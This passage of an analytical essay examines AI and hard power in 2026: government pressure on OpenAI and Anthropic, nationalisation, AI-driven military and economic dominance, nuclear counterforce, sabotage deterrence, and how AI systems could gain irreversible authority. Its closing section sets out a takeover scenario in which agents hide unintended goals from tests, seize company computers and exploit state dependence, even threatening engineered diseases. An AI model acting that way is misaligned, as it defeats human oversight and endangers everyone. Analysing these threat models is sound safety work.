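The limits ended on 8 July. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the launch, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). That was legally accurate. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had just seen its closest rival lose two products overnight.

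*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the result of these events an involuntary licensing system, and so did *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the lack of public rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could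 not tell which models it covered.

A system of requests works as long as companies fear the consequences of refusing. OpenAI lost about 12 days of full sales by agreeing, a small loss compared with an open fight. A company that expected to be far ahead of everyone else within those 12 days might have refused.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In June the government wanted Anthropic to stop supplying something. Their other dispute began because the government wanted fewer limits on what Anthropic supplied, and neither side gave in.

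Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the company to relax them, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. At the time, American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, giving the Pentagon another supplier.

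The government had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, the president's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | A separate designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
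| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| The court's view of the government's motive | To make a public example of a critic | To resolve a dispute over a contract term |

Judge Lin found almost nothing to support the government's actions, calling the record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for "arrogance" in criticising them, and that they had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model. The government had already retreated from its broadest claims. Its lawyers told the court that military contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according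 to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal update.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority considered Claude a risk because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and because the company and the government disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The judges did not need to believe that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and they left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance this risk against others. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"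 (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Henderson's objection matters well beyond this case. A supplier that tells an army in advance what its software will refuse to do has not hidden a loyalty in it. If suppliers are penalised as heavily for disclosing such limits as for sabotage, they have less reason to disclose them. But if the software stops in the middle of an operation, the commander has the same problem whether or not the contract mentioned that it might.

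Both rulings remained in effect in late November because they concern different orders under different laws. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic against the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

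Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon can still choose its suppliers, but it no longer has Anthropic's product. Neither ruling obliges Anthropic to supply a version of Claude without the restrictions. The company's value still rose, and by late September it was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. A state can shut down a product with one letter, but it needs engineers' cooperation to build a new one, and threatening them may not produce good work.

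The Pentagon could do without Claude because OpenAI's models were about as good. Under Cotra's first premise, no other model would be comparable, and an army that excluded the leading company's AI would be choosing to fight with something much worse. In April the same appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, saying that doing so would mean managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. The court's reluctance to interfere with military supplies in wartime helped the government against Anthropic. If the government depended on a single company, the same wartime urgency could help that company in a dispute with anyone else, including Congress.

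### The September commitment

On 29 September about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House, among them Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Trump and the leaders of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, its main provisions encourage companies to adopt internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said meant each company's own board.

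Nobody used a legal power here, and the document creates none. No public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that ignores them. The speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" but did not specify them. The companies gave up very little. The government settled for less than it had obtained from Anthropic three months earlier, even though OpenAI's intrusions had become public only days before.

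The commitment shows what the president wanted, but it doesn't show the most he could have imposed. The Commerce Department still had the powers it used in June, and Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory problems. The commitment still bears on Cotra's fourth premise, because if AI companies report mainly to their own boards, a government will learn about a dangerous project only when somebody chooses to tell it.

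### Nationalisation

A government that doesn't trust an AI company could take it over. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the United States to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman, a journalist, sees this as a question of sovereignty because a few rich people control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over industry.

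The law is a serious obstacle to a US government takeover of an AI company. The Defense Production Act lets a president make companies fill government orders first and direct scarce materials, but Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. President Wilson's takeover of the railways in 1917 lasted until 1920, but a statute supported it and the owners received compensation. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and a company worth $2 trillion would cost more than a quarter of annual federal spending.

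Congress could remove the first obstacle with a new law. A determined president might also ignore it for a while, as the June directive suggests. Anthropic obeyed that directive without waiting for a court to decide whether it was lawful. The steel case took two months to settle, which could be a very long time during an intelligence explosion.

A government that nationalised an AI company could take its buildings and model weights more easily than it could keep its researchers. Researchers can resign, and those who built the model might be the only people who could tell whether someone had tampered with it. If they left for a rival, the government might be left with a model that was no longer the best. The government could reduce this risk by keeping managers and pay as they were and changing only who gave the final orders, which would be closer to partial nationalisation.

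In a comment under Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought partial or full state control much more likely than the outcome Cotra fears. In Linch's scenario, the executive branch would decide which models come out and what values developers train into them. The events of June already resemble the first half of that prediction.

Nationalising AI companies would address the threat of a company defying the state, but it would make it easier for a president to misuse AI. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance, and defend that refusal in court, because it was a separate organisation with its own money and lawyers. The head of a government AI laboratory could resign in protest, but the president would then appoint someone else. A legislature could give the laboratory an independent board, as central banks have, but the board would need the power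 to deny the president's staff access to the model weights.

### When the leader and the company agree

In the disputes of 2026, the government could shut down a company's model, and a company could refuse to let the government use its model for certain purposes. Segal wants a predictable balance of power between AI firms and the state, and sees the dispute over Claude as evidence that there isn't one yet. Still, a dispute in which each side can resist the other may be safer than a partnership in which a leader and a company help each other escape everyone else's control.

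An AI company and a political leader can each supply what the other lacks. The company can offer surveillance, propaganda and AI advisers that answer to the leader, in return for contracts, protection from lawsuits, permission to build data centres, and trouble for its competitors. The bargain could start with ordinary favours and never include an explicit plan to seize power. The Center for American Progress describes how far it might go if the rules for releasing models were secret. Before an election, officials could approve one political party as a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models, and leave out the other. They could also delay one company's model while allowing a release from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but without public rules, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

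Such an alliance also gets around most of the objections to Cotra's argument. A company acting alone has to hide its plans from the government and keep operating if the police come. With the president on its side, it no longer has to hide from the people who command the police, and it can get chips and electricity by government order. It also needs a much smaller lead, because the state's existing forces can do whatever the AI can't. Judges could still rule against both partners, as Lin did against one, and a legislature could withhold money. Rival companies have the strongest motive to expose the deal and the technical knowledge to explain it, so an alliance would probably try to weaken them early.

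The partners would also have to worry about each other. Russian businessmen helped to finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 and gained great influence over his government. In 2003, under his successor Vladimir Putin, police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and the state then broke up his oil company. His money could not protect him from people who still took orders from the president. With this in mind, a chief executive might want the police to depend on the company's AI before the partnership ended, and a leader might insist on having a copy of the weights and his own engineers who could run it.

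## Whether one country could gain lasting military dominance through AI

A leader and a company that had escaped every check at home would still face other countries, some of them with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), quotes this definition. A country with such an advantage could dominate all its rivals even if they combined against it.

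Lasting military dominance means far more than having a technological lead or the world's largest economy. In 1948 the United States had both, with close to half of the world's industrial output and the only atomic bombs. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin that June, and Communists won the Chinese civil war the following year. Lasting dominance is also much harder to achieve than victory in a single war. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks in 1991, but that didn't mean the United States could have conquered Russia or China.

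The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require safety from present and future attacks as well as the power to destroy. North Korea could perhaps destroy a foreign city, but it can't dominate anyone by doing so.

The argument that AI could give one country this advantage has four links:

1. A lead in AI becomes a wide gap in ability.
2. The gap produces much better weapons and much more industry.
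3. The leading country can then prevent or survive nuclear retaliation.
4. Its government is willing to use the advantage.

Rivals also have to fail to stop it in time.

### From a lead to a gap

Task length, which Mozilla used to compare open-weight and closed models, is one measure of the gap. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls it the "time horizon". The usual version, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is the length that a system is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a rival follows the same path 12 months behind, the leader's systems can handle tasks longer by a factor of

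2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

The same lead amounts to a factor of about 3 in time horizon if the doubling time is seven months, the long-run trend in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

The doubling time in this measurement is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the factor of 10 between 8 and 13. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

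Even when measured reliably, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can represent very different gains, depending on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

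None of these figures measures military power. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, and METR notes that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. A system that finishes a month-long programming project in an afternoon might write better missile guidance software, but the air force would still have to test it and would need missiles to install it in. Nobody knows how many missiles or trained crews a tenfold longer time horizon is equivalent to, and the answer surely differs between hacking and holding a mountain pass.

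The gap between the leading country and its rivals could widen sharply in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Suppose full automation makes research five times as fast, and a rival fully automates its research six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace.

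Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether such acceleration could continue without more chips. He thinks AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views. But a shortage could still slow research later, and some methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but still calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. If progress slowed once AI research was fully automated, a rival a year behind would have time to catch up.

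### Outgrowing everyone else

An AI lead could also pay for dominance by making one country much richer than the rest. A country with a quarter of world output is one-third the size of everyone else combined. At 90% it would be nine times their size, so it has to grow by a factor of 27 relative to them. If its growth rate is higher by *g*, compounded continuously, this takes

*t* = ln(27) / *g*

That would take about 110 years if a country's economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, and about 11 years if it grew 30 points faster. China's economy grew perhaps 7 points faster than the world's in its best years, and at that rate it would take 47 years. No large country has ever sustained a 30-point advantage.

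Davidson's essay for Forethought explains how growth could become that fast. Today, a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. If AI and robots did the work, it could, and the new workers would produce still more output and still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. In the essay's simplest model, output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one country is twice as large as another and grows at 3% a year to begin with, while the smaller one grows at 1.5%. The larger country is 3.5 times as large after 20 years and 11 times as large after 30. Soon afterwards the formula makes its output infinite, so the model must fail before then, but a country might be dominant by that time.

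Trade weakens this argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before this mechanism favours it. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

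No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output to a third everywhere, which would still leave the leading country with more than half of world output. That country could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously. A follower can adopt an invention without discovering it, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories are. A superintelligent system might teach German workers to build better robots in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop such transfers. He thinks an alliance that extended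 today's chip export controls is the most likely to try, though a small group that had taken over the government might too.

How much copying limits a leader's advantage depends on how many times the leader's economy doubles before rivals copy its methods. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output and begins doubling, while the others stay the same size until they copy its methods and then grow just as fast. If copying takes two doublings, the leader ends up with 57% of world output. To reach 90%, it needs a head start of almost five doublings, which is nearly five years if output doubles annually but about five months if it doubles monthly. AI models currently spread to rivals within months, while no company outside the Netherlands has managed to sell a copy of ASML's best lithography machines in more than a decade.

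Secrecy might also become easier. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that if AI systems did all the sensitive research, there would be no human employees to leak it and no role a human spy could fill. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a severe embargo. A small nation would find these conditions hard to meet.

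### How quickly factories can multiply

Researchers at Forethought call the growth of an economy built by AI-directed robots an "industrial explosion". AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* explains that an AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* uses data on what industries buy from each other to suggest that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. If a country with a quarter of world output grew this fast while the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, its share would reach 90% in about five years.

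In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots by themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom, which depends on technology that doesn't exist. They discuss doubling times as short as a week, though natural resources would set a limit.

Robot production is growing much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years on average. Most components are plentiful, but manufacturers can make only enough high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is 30 times current humanoid production. At the average pace, production would take nearly 15 years to reach that limit, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. Half a million robots would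 equal, in number, about 0.3% of the American workforce.

AI could design a better gearbox quickly, but someone would still have to build the factory that makes it. Concrete has to set, furnaces need power lines, and a new factory's first products often have faults that appear only in use. These delays would shrink as robots took over construction, but the first new factories would depend on today's slow ones.

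They also make a lead in AI less decisive. China makes nearly a third of the world's manufactured goods, so even with slightly worse AI, it might be able to expand its industry faster than the United States. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could win the industrial race despite losing the AI race. Such a state could clear land and move workers without waiting for planning appeals. But if the United States cut off its access to advanced chips, it might not have enough AI to run the new factories.

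A temporary industrial lead might become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. Davidson suggests that a country with 90% of world output could claim about 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share even after others had copied all its technology. But its rivals could foresee this and would have good reason to act before it made its first claims.

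### Finding every missile

Even a country with 90% of world output would have to fear a rival that could destroy its cities. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that the Cold War superpowers never fought a total war because each could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could change this by letting a country disarm a nuclear rival in a few hours.

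Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives three ways AI research might help a country carry out a disarming nuclear strike. It could locate submarines and mobile launchers. It could make missiles so accurate that the strike killed relatively few people, which would make it easier to justify politically. And it could improve defences against any missiles that survived. An attacker might also try to disable the systems that carry launch orders.

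Mobile launchers are hard to hit because they can move while a missile is on its way. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour, last seen 30 minutes before impact, could be anywhere in an area of about 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, the attacker needs about 70 warheads to cover that area. If satellites and AI can update the warhead's target until five minutes before impact, two warheads are enough. Fast, continuous tracking could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads needed, though roads, tunnels and decoys would change these figures.

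Submarines are hard to detect because light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater. AI can pick a faint sound out of a noisy recording, but only if a microphone was close enough to record it. A country would have to place sensors across vast areas of ocean without its rivals noticing or cutting the cables. Quiet submarines in the open Atlantic would be much harder to find than noisier ones that stay near their own coast.

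The attacker also has to find nearly everything. Suppose a rival has 300 separate targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The probability that it destroys them all is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. For a 90% chance of complete success, it would need to destroy each target with a probability of 99.96%. In reality the results would not be independent. If the attacker's method of finding submarines worked, it might work on the whole fleet, and if it had a hidden fault, the whole fleet might survive. Nobody could test the complete plan in advance, because the only realistic test would be the attack itself.

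Missile defence could stop a few surviving warheads, but a single submarine can launch dozens. If a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each of 30 warheads, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets through. A defence that stopped 99% would still let at least one through about a quarter of the time. Above the atmosphere, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so AI would need some other measurable difference to tell them apart.

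Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a Foreign Affairs article on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction, and discussed it with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They think deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would need near-certain success against several kinds of weapon at once while its rivals worked on countermeasures. These obstacles seem very strong against the AI of 2026 but less reassuring against systems that had done decades of ordinary research in a year, although even those systems would need time to build and install the sensors such an attack would require.

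### How a threatened rival responds

AI can also help the side that expects to be attacked. An early report by RAND, the American research organisation, described Status-6, a Russian nuclear drone designed to cross the ocean by itself at about 100 kilometres an hour and avoid anti-submarine defences. It would take almost three days to travel from the Russian Arctic to New York, but retaliation doesn't have to be quick to deter an attack. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), another RAND report, advises the American military to use AI for deception as well as mass, and a country could also use AI deception to hide its launchers.

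However, a rival may act dangerously long before anyone can disarm it. Government Executive (2018) quotes RAND's finding that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security". A government that expected its missiles to become vulnerable soon might order crews to launch as soon as a warning arrived, build more missiles, or let more officers use them without further approval. Each of these would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* examines what countries believe about technological progress as well as the progress itself, because those beliefs affect the risks they take.

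Predictions that nuclear deterrence was ending have been premature before. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning in 2023. No nuclear power has attempted a disarming strike since 2006. This shows that governments still fear retaliation, but not whether such a strike would have succeeded.

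### What the December 2026 hacking test adds

Hacking is the military skill in which AI has improved most visibly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a British government test in which AI systems tried to take over a simulated company network. In April 2026, a model first completed the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

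| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

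The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test's main limitations: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert defender might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also consistent with a true success rate of around 80%.

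The result still supports the first half of the argument for dominance. In about seven months, the best AI systems went from beating a weak network to beating a hardened one, so a country with a seven-month lead might be able to enter networks that its rival considered safe. It could use that access to steal weapon designs or shut down ports.

Nuclear command systems are much harder to attack than a company network. Governments keep the most important parts off the internet, use several separate channels, and plan for those channels to fail. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, so an attacker who disabled every computer in London could still face retaliation from a submarine. Hacking might delay retaliation by some hours, but that would help only an attacker who could find the missiles in that time.

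A lead in hacking may also be brief, because each attack gives the victim a chance to discover how it worked. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking too. The AI Security Institute found that their lag had shrunk since its 2025 tests, but warned that this finding might not hold after the more recent jumps in ability.

### The will to use an advantage

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some American officials and intellectuals suggested a preventive war, but President Truman never attempted one. The reasons were partly moral and political, and partly practical. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. The American monopoly is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if it could win with almost no losses.

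Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's explanation that people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. This caution would protect rivals as long as a disarming strike against them remained a gamble. A leader who trusted an AI system's assurance that the strike would succeed might be less cautious.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world economically would have to restrict trade and guard its technology for years, but its government would never have to order an attack that might kill millions of people. Once its economy was ten times as large as everyone else's combined, it could build defences and weapons on a scale that no rival could match. Voters might object to becoming poorer in the meantime, or to excluding friendly democracies, but they would probably object less if the government presented each restriction as an ordinary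 security measure.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals can see a country approaching dominance and might act before it gets there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, the others would disrupt its project. They could begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, and bomb data centres if that failed. Each state would know this and so would not try. To keep a small attack from turning into a large war, the paper asks states to explain how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

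Data centres make good targets because they take years to build. Destroying a few could set a project back much further than a spy could. States have sabotaged technology before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether states could judge a rival's progress well enough, or stop it reliably enough, for the threat to work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needs a clearer and earlier line that states must not cross. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, whereas AI progress is gradual and some of the most important steps are software changes that satellites can't detect.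 States that attack too early risk a war over an ordinary commercial project, but if they wait for proof, the leader may already be able to defend itself.

A simple calculation shows why the more effective threats are less believable. Let *p* be the probability that the leader's project would give it dominance, *D* the rival's loss if that happens, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *W* the expected cost of the leader's response. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival only when

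*p* > *W* / (*sD*)

If *D* is 100, a cyberattack that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of working is worthwhile once *p* passes 10%. A missile strike that costs 40 and has an 80% chance of working is worthwhile only once *p* passes 50%. A rival might therefore try many small acts of sabotage but hesitate to launch a missile strike, even though the strike is more likely to work. The leader could weaken the threat further by spreading its chips over many sites or burying them.

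The threat of attack could also make a project more dangerous, because a leader who expected an attack might hurry, keep outside inspectors away and connect the project to the armed forces for protection. Inspections would reduce that danger if they convinced rivals that nobody was close to dominance, but the leader would have to reveal a good deal about its most valuable technology.

### Countries without frontier AI

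Most countries could neither win this race nor sabotage the winner. Segal describes an AI world dominated by the United States and China. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to gain an advantage in one part of the supply chain, which could help to create a multipolar world where several powers can check each other. They also hope that using AI well throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Segal warns that if AI starts to improve itself, the middle powers may never catch up.

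Some other countries could slow a leader down, because it needs Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. This influence is greatest before the leader can make its own, so a government that waited until dominance was obvious might have nothing to withhold that the leader still needed. Most of these supplier countries also rely on American protection, and few of them would want to use their influence against the United States.

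Davidson points out that a country that joins the leading bloc, the more obvious choice, could later be shut out by other members. If 100 people had equal shares of world output, 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Before helping the United States outgrow China, allies might therefore want part ownership of US chips and models, or some other guarantee that they would not be next.

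A government that lost confidence in its protector might decide that a few nuclear missiles would protect it more cheaply than a frontier model. But a new nuclear power would probably start with a small arsenal, which is easier to destroy. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each missile, it would have a 90% chance of destroying an entire arsenal of ten, compared with 5% for an arsenal of 300.

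## Whether AI systems themselves could hold the power

By the test used so far, an AI system holds hard power only if it can prevail when its owners try to stop it. It could prevail by resisting them, or because stopping it would do them too much harm. For example, a government that automates its defences to keep up with a rival may later find that it can't safely turn them off.

### Delegated and irreversible authority

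An AI system is a tool when a person makes each important decision and the system helps carry it out, as when a pilot picks a target and software guides the drone for the last stretch. It has delegated authority when it makes decisions itself but people can take the authority back without losing more than they would accept, as with a bank's loan software. The authority is irreversible when people can't take it back, either because the system would stop them or because they would lose something they can't do without.

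*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes changing the goals later. It also treats control as existing at several levels. A minister who no longer decides which missiles to intercept may still decide whether the country goes to war.

Suppose a small state has a hostile neighbour whose missiles arrive four minutes after launch. Human crews are too slow, so an AI system runs the radars and interceptors. By law the defence minister may switch it off at any time, but the defences would then fail within minutes, and after a few years nobody remembers how to run them by hand. The expected loss from switching the system off is

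*R* = *pL*

where *p* is the chance that the neighbour attacks during the outage and *L* is the damage an attack would do. If *p* is 5% and *L* is 1,000, *R* is 50. A government that weighs only these costs will put up with any decision by the system that does less than 50 units of harm, and will switch it off over anything worse. The system's authority is therefore irreversible in small matters and delegated in large ones. In a crisis *p* might rise to 50% and *R* to 500, so the government would have to tolerate ten times as much harm, although nobody had changed the law. A second system from another supplier, or crews who practise running the radars, would bring *R* down again.

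Dependence like this doesn't necessarily give the AI system any power, just as cities' heavy dependence on electricity doesn't put the grid in charge of them. If the system only tries to intercept missiles, the state's dependence gives leverage to anyone else who can threaten to switch it off, such as the supplier or a hacker. The system itself would hold hard power if it did something the government had forbidden and the government let it continue because a shutdown was too dangerous. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it.

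The philosopher Adam Bales examines when more power for AI would mean less for people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument for AI seeking power concerns power-to, because money and technology help with almost any goal. It takes a further argument to show that people would lose out, and Bales describes three ways they might:

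- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but the players agreed to it and benefit from it.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. In the missile example, citizens also live normally, but they have lost part of their say over defence. Some philosophers would add that the system dominates these citizens if it could exploit their dependence without regard for their interests, even if it never does. Bales focuses on cases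 where AI systems actually use such power.

### The argument for a takeover

Several researchers have described how AI systems could go from doing people's work to ruling them, including Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt. Their accounts differ, but a common version has five steps:

1. AI companies hand most of their work to AI agents, including building and testing the next generation of agents.
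2. Some agents have goals that nobody intended, and tests fail to reveal them.
3. Those agents gain control of the company's computers and of the models it trains next.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models.
5. The models use this dependence to seize hard power before people can replace them.

Cotra's argument that a company could overpower a state relies on the same dependence, but in this scenario the company has lost control too. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described other leverage that AI systems could use before they had their own armies, such as threatening to release engineered diseases or offering to help one human faction against another.

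Whether an AI system with a faulty goal would seek power depends partly on how limited that goal is. Bales contrasts a trading system that must advise on one trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has little reason to seize anything, while the second would gain from every extra resource and might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such unlimited goals, and calls the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

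Bales also suggests that domination may require AI of middling ability, because a weak system couldn't rule people and an extremely strong one might not need their labour or be threatened by them. An extremely strong system with unlimited goals could still harm people without ruling them, by taking the resources they live on.

### Steckler's reply

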